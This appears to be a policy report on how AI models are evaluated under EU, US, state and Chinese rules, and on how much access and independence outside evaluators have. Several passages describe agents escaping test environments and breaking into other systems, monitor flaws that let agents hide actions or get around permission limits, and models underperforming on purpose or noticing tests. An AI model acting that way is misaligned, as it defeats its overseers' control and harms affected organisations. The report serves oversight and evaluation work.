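Under the Code, an independent evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. A qualified evaluator knows the risk in question, has experience testing models, keeps sensitive information secure and agrees to protect trade secrets.

These criteria need interpretation, so the AI Office held an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists in evaluating models and in AI governance. The Commission selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants liked much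 of it but raised concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

The AI Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October. The report gives the office's current views, which may change, so the scoring system is not yet binding on developers. A developer that hires an evaluator today has to judge for itself whether the AI Office will later accept that evaluator as independent, and the scoring system would help with that judgment.

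### The Commission's own evaluations (law)

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes. The first is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

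Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission specifies the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask a company for source code, model weights and any access that the company gives its own employees, and it can require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

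The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It checks whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must also declare their interests. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it does not choose the expert. The workshop did not cover these experts, so an evaluator could in principle qualify to work for a developer under the Code but not for the Commission.

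A developer that refuses access risks a fine, but the Commission must first give it at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and finds that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

The lack of a definition also affects Article 92. It allows the Commission to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned", partly to check the developer's compliance, but no test of a model can show whether its developer reported an incident on time. The Commission can ask about such things through formal information requests, and before it demands access, it can discuss internal testing and procedures with the company. It remains unclear how far the power to evaluate a model lets officials examine the company that developed it.

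On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first set of information requests, which asked some developers about safety, security, monitoring and their use of independent external evaluators, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can then conduct its own evaluation.

### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

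The AI Act exempts some of the work that most needs containment. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. This exemption became an urgent issue when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

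Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That is a sensible policy but an awkward reading of the text. The exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market or into service, not on whether the model stayed in its test environment. In EU law, a company places a product on the market by supplying it commercially, and a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone. The Act as adopted in 2024 did exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defined this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which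 does not fit an accidental break-in well.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks that come from development. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Lexis+ cites a Commission question-and-answer paper recognising that some duties of model providers relate to the development stage. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the inquiry say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger for a model that the company later releases in the EU than for one that never leaves the company.

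Apollo Research instead reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, whether to customers or inside the company. Training a model and experimenting on it would be exempt, but the exemption would end once staff used the model for ordinary work. Apollo Research accepts that the legal status of general-purpose models used only inside a company is still uncertain.

On the widest reading of the exemption, the Act would require a developer to have tested its model by launch day but would not regulate how dangerously it ran the tests. The dispute may soon reach a formal stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, and the Commission received their replies to its questions about the incidents on 24 November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January.

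### Executive Order 14409 (in force, but voluntary for developers)

The US order of 2 June 2026 does not define evaluation. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it crosses the threshold in the order's classified hacking tests. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

A developer can choose to ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it and the government select together. These partners get early access in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later.

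The order gives outside evaluators no role and sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. It provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance, but this does not stop Congress from creating such a requirement.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether the order covers their model, because the criteria are classified. The public also gets no chance to comment on them, as it usually would on a federal standard. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only companies that might take part would see the framework. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners either, and wants NIST to publish some.

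Developers' testing agreements with NIST are separate from the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### The White House accord (voluntary pledge)

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

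- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The outsider's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is closer to auditing the company than to testing its models, and it judges the controls against the company's own intentions. Under the accord, if a company intends its monitor to review 1% of what its agents do, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works without considering whether 1% is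 enough.

The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so one company could hire security testers to attack its controls while another hires accountants to read its records. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply, and sets no penalties.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Until then, the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment, unless another law covers the same conduct.

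### State laws in California and New York (law)

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

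When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using models internally. Article 55 leaves unclear whether it covers internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

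The act does not define "evaluator" or require an outside audit. A company can comply by reporting that no third party was involved. It could also describe a contractor's two-day benchmark run and a three-month investigation in much the same terms, so the disclosure is informative only if the company adds detail.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published safety frameworks, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

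### Bills in Congress (proposals)

Three proposals would go further, but none was law in early December 2026. The publication Transformer reported that month that all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, give the government a way to block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

The proposed laws differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

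If the government blocked a model, the developer could argue in court that a test did not measure the danger it was meant to measure, or that the evaluator had used an unrealistic harness.

### China's numerical tests (law, with a technical standard)

China has written much more specific tests, though for a different kind of risk. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee explained how to do this in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became the basis of a national standard.

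Under the 2024 document, the provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also sample at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

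The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. If a provider refuses to correct a breach of the rules, authorities can order it to suspend its service. A company knows what it must do to pass, which Article 55 does not specify. But the tests mostly concern prohibited content, including political content, and would not reveal whether a model could break into a network. The provider also compiles its own question bank, so the test could be easy despite its precise pass mark.

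### Duties by actor

| Actor | Law in force | Voluntary commitments | Proposed in Congress | What "evaluation" leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU: evaluate models with systemic risk and give the Commission access. California: publish risk assessments and any third-party role. China: run content tests | EU Code: use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. US order: offer models early. Accord: have outsiders check controls | MONITOR Act: get approval before release. SAFE AI Act: accept liability for unintended harm | Whether Article 55 requires studies of users, or of staff using the model |
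| Government | EU: may evaluate models, restrict them and fine developers, after following set procedures | US order: measure the hacking ability of models that developers offer | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Whether Article 92 lets officials examine a company's practices as part of evaluating its model |
| Outside evaluator | EU: if the Commission appoints it, stay independent and protect secrets | EU Code: be qualified, secure and independent. Accord: be independent, with no further criteria | SAFE AI Act: government evaluators work inside companies | Whether the accord requires tests of the controls or only a review of records, and what involvement California developers must disclose |

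## How much access and time an outside evaluator needs

The EU's Code of Practice tells signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. It gives a figure only for time, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice evaluators often get days instead of weeks, and can do little more than send the model prompts and read its responses.

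Work like that still counts as an evaluation under the shared wording proposed earlier, but limited access restricts the conclusions it can support. A success in one afternoon shows that the model has the skill. After a failure, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or would have shown it with deeper access or another week of testing.

### Three levels of access

A developer can give an outside evaluator access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access shows evaluators only what the model writes, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. It also lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators read and change the model's internal activity and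 use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these into three access levels (ALs), which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with written reasoning, versions that have no training to refuse, and safety filters on or off | Grey-box, with further training, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box, with direct access to the filters |
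| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

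More access should reduce false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. At AL1, much of the gain comes from the versions without refusal training, because evaluators otherwise can't tell a refusal from ignorance. Written reasoning can also reveal that a model is failing on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) calls reading it a primary method for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested, but this catches only suspicions the model writes down.

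Log-probabilities, which become available at AL2, help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 200 answers has about a 2% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is even if it never appears in the sample. If the answer is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 in turn, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. The method suits short answers that the evaluator can write out in advance. It works much less well when a model reasons at length first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning.

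Further training at AL2 can also bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden. At AL3, evaluators can search inside the model for signs that it is lying or holding back, and can alter its internal state directly instead of looking for the right prompt.

More access and time should also reduce false positives, in which an evaluator overestimates a danger. Evaluators with more time can rerun a test that the model unexpectedly passed, and those who know what was in the training data may discover that the model had already seen the answers.

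The evidence for AL3, the top level, is indirect. When the taxonomy came out in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the evidence came from work with models whose weights are public. The time requirements are also weak. The paper says AL1 gives evaluators too little time to design their own tests, yet it sets the same minimum time for AL1 and AL2.

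### What deeper access costs the developer

An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct some of the weights. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack, and a list of the safeguards' weaknesses would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Developers also need staff to set up and supervise the access.

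Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think existing precautions can handle most of the risk up to AL2. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators query the model through a restricted interface. Temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and activity logs reduce the risk further.

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried another precaution on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Encrypted test questions and model weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The enclave kept the questions and the weights confidential during the test. This was a black-box test, in which AVERI graded the model's answers. The pilot is good evidence that enclaves can protect secrets in such tests, but it doesn't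 show whether they would work for the heavier computations of a white-box test.

### Four business days with Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. NPR reported that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

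Other evaluators have similar deadlines. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. All of these periods are too short even for AL1, however good the access was otherwise.

SecureBio's four business days spanned six calendar days, or 144 hours. A run on the Zero Energy network took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours, so an evaluator could fit in only three such runs one after another. Running many at once would produce more data but not give the evaluator more chances to read the transcripts, find a fault in the set-up, fix it and start again. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses, because they have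 to rely on existing tools and public benchmarks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that set how extensive outside evaluations must be. Developers can reply that a longer wait delays useful products, and that a model may change so much in 20 days that the version evaluators test is not the one sold. Evaluators could mostly avoid the second problem by building and debugging their tests on an early version, then rerunning the most important ones on the final model.

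Evaluators can at least publish their deadlines until they are given more time. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes that every evaluation report state the evaluator's access to resources and five other kinds of context, such as the evaluator's identity and the evaluation's scope. Readers can tell from SecureBio's disclosure that finding no problems would have been weak evidence, which they couldn't tell from a system card that mentioned only "external testing".

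### Moving evaluators inside

An outside evaluator with access only to the model could not determine whether the developer's monitors catch misbehaving agents, even after a year. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators need to work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Inspectors of banks and nuclear plants already work this way.

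In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitors and found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify traffic from internal agents, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator using a copy of the monitoring system built for outsiders would probably have missed the flaw, because the copy might not have contained it.

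Embedding evaluators can also be safer than giving them equally deep remote access. The developer doesn't have to send credentials over the internet and can require evaluators to use the developer's computers. But people on site overhear conversations and pick up know-how unrelated to their task.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can watch models develop in training, follow decisions about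 building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, which raises doubts about its independence.

Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic intended, but not of what Accenture's staff have been able to examine.

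### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already tried embedding one researcher each at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, though they did not publish an account until 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

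The two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. They also found a possible way for agents to get around their permission limits. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. The pilot is strong evidence that two people with good access can find serious problems in three weeks. But outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were, or whether the summary leaves out more serious ones.

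Evaluators who work in the developer's office may still lack the access they need. METR and Redwood separately spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

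### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. The table draws on press reports and on the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI and Apollo.

| Evaluator | Task | What it can see | Whom it can talk to | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Judge whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
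| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No specific terms announced | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
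| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No specific terms announced | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo can publish relevant information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers should therefore be able to see where evidence is missing, which the summer pilot did not allow.

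METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would get deeper access and learn how test results influence release decisions.

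Of the evaluators, Goodfire appears to have the access to models' inner workings that comes closest to AL3, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and is the least directed at informing the public. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says the November agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

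Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident before the company fired him. He accuses OpenAI of quietly retreating from the pledge, and he thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. ITPro reports that the company also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. The accord's terms include an independent check of safety controls but don't mention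 employee-like access.

The restrictions stem from a common fear among AI companies that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Evaluators pose a particular risk because the same few organisations work for several competing developers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose limiting each evaluator's access to what the task requires and barring evaluators from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Some US bank examiners face a one-year restriction of this kind. With strong enough rules, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to leave for a rival immediately. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods and a secure on-site environment, so there is less reason to also restrict whom evaluators may talk to.

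On an ordinary reading of Altman's words, the critics are right. An employee can usually talk to colleagues without asking permission and stays longer than six weeks. OpenAI could fairly object that few employees see everything either. Charnock, Williams and colleagues account for this by comparing evaluators with staff who do similar work, but they also want a developer to grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse.

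Access that falls short of the pledge may still be adequate for some tasks. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of tests from the tests, the results and a few conversations. Apollo's claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to check that way, because staff who aren't on OpenAI's list may have seen odd behaviour that no monitor flagged. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Weeks before it signed, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" without the necessary access, resources and influence on decisions.

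### Counting what less access misses

Both sides argue largely from examples. METR's discoveries inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that embedded evaluators find things others would miss, but nobody tested this by giving a second team less access to the same systems.

A developer could make that comparison by planting 20 known faults in a model and its monitoring system, then giving equally skilled teams different levels of access. If the AL1 teams found an average of 8 faults and the AL3 teams found 15, the false negative rates would be 60% and 25%. The developer could measure false positives by counting reported faults that did not exist. Several teams would be needed at each level, since one unusually good team could otherwise make its level of access look better than it is.

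Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Researchers could instead estimate how many real faults everyone has missed by using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 faults, a second team working independently finds 10, and 6 of these are faults the first team also found, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy faults.

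The effect of extra time is easier to study. An evaluator who has 20 business days could record a provisional conclusion after day 4 and another after day 10, then publish both with the final one. If the conclusion rarely changed after day 4, SecureBio's short deadline would matter much less than it seems to. If it often changed, developers would find it harder to defend giving evaluators less than a week.

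Researchers could run much of the experiment without a developer's permission by using models with public weights and showing the internals to some teams but not others. But a developer would have to take part to measure how much an evaluator misses without internal records, live monitoring systems or conversations with staff, which is the question that divides OpenAI from its critics.

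## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they examine

An evaluator who gains deep access to a company risks losing it, because the company can decline to invite them back. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from anyone who supplies resources for the work. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat tests, and to keep assessing models over time.

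Independence can fail in at least six ways:

- The developer pays the evaluator and can stop paying.
- The developer, or one of its rivals, owns part of the evaluator.
- The evaluator needs the developer's permission to test the next model.
- Someone on the team used to work for the developer, hopes to work there, or has a partner or close friend who does.
- The developer can delay, edit or block the report.
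- The evaluator, or an employee who talks to the evaluator, fears retaliation for an unwelcome finding.

An evaluator can depend on a developer in more than one way, and a remedy for one kind of dependence may not help with another. For example, a charity's grant can free an evaluator from relying on a developer's fees, but the evaluator still needs the developer to grant access.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it leaves to disclosure

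Evaluators wrote AEF-1, the standard that they and their colleagues now follow. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025 under the full title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, founded the Forum and chairs it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's authors.

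AEF-1 is a standard that applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to make at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally to access its internals, with enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. They also need autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard includes a checklist covering these conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio used the checklist when it disclosed that it had four business days with Astra.

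Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the main clauses on conflicts of interest. Clause 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Clause 2.4 requires only that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest". Of the more specific items that follow, item 3 covers equity stakes, including a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Item 5 is a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

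Item 5 belongs to the disclosure clause, so answering yes does not by itself breach that clause. As worded, the clause would let a team assessing OpenAI include a part-time OpenAI employee if the team disclosed this. Control by the developer is forbidden, but most personal and financial ties short of control only have to be made public.

### The Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the Forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

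1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board directly, and redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
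4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should get the access that senior employees doing comparable risk assessments have, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The first condition is stricter than AEF-1. It rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, while AEF-1's clause 2.2 covers only the developer under assessment. It also rules out significant side business, which AEF-1 leaves readers to weigh. But the letter has no checklist and nobody to enforce it, and its signatories want such conditions codified.

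The fourth condition protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, even though the fifth condition depends on those employees being candid.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In November, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argued that the Forum's members are too close to the industry for the public to trust them as overseers. According to his map of their links, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run a philanthropic group's AI programme. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement in oil or tobacco.

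People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and in December he published his criticism of its text. He compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in academic publishing and medicine. The clauses he quotes support most of his points, though some less fully than others.

He is right that item 5 misses recent jobs, finished consulting work and pending offers, because it covers only simultaneous work. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted the paper. One of his examples is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. A contributor to the report had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this.

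The general wording of clause 2.4 is broader than item 5, however. Most people would call a job offer from the company under assessment a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would arguably breach the clause even though no question covers job offers. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR reported the talks in its own disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, but readers could learn about them only because METR volunteered more than the question required.

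His point about competitors is also consistent with clause 2.2, which doesn't prevent OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, although item 3 would require the evaluator to disclose OpenAI's stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write their guidelines. They count a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panellist with such a tie can discuss the recommendations it affects but not vote on them.

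Goodfire is a current example. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter would not clearly exclude Goodfire, since a minority investor may neither own nor govern a company.

He also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Neither the control clause nor the employment question mentions donors. A grant from a donor with a large shareholding in a developer would not count as control by the developer under clause 2.2, because the donor is not the developer. Clause 2.4 might cover the grant, depending on how broadly the evaluator interprets "potential conflicts of interest", but a standard should not leave that interpretation to the person with the conflict.

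The criticism shows what the rules permit much better than it shows that anyone has distorted a result. METR has published findings that the companies it examines can't have welcomed, including its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. This is some evidence against capture, though outsiders can't count the findings that evaluators softened or never looked for. It is also unclear which way any bias would run. A donor who thinks AI may destroy humanity might welcome an alarming report, while a shareholder would prefer a reassuring one, and some donors are also shareholders.

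### METR's free access and Accenture's other business

METR is funded by donations, but it depends on the companies it assesses. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". NDTV adds that METR uses the free computation for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

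Under METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test for a staff conflict is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself, and Bak-Coleman thinks the public would answer differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

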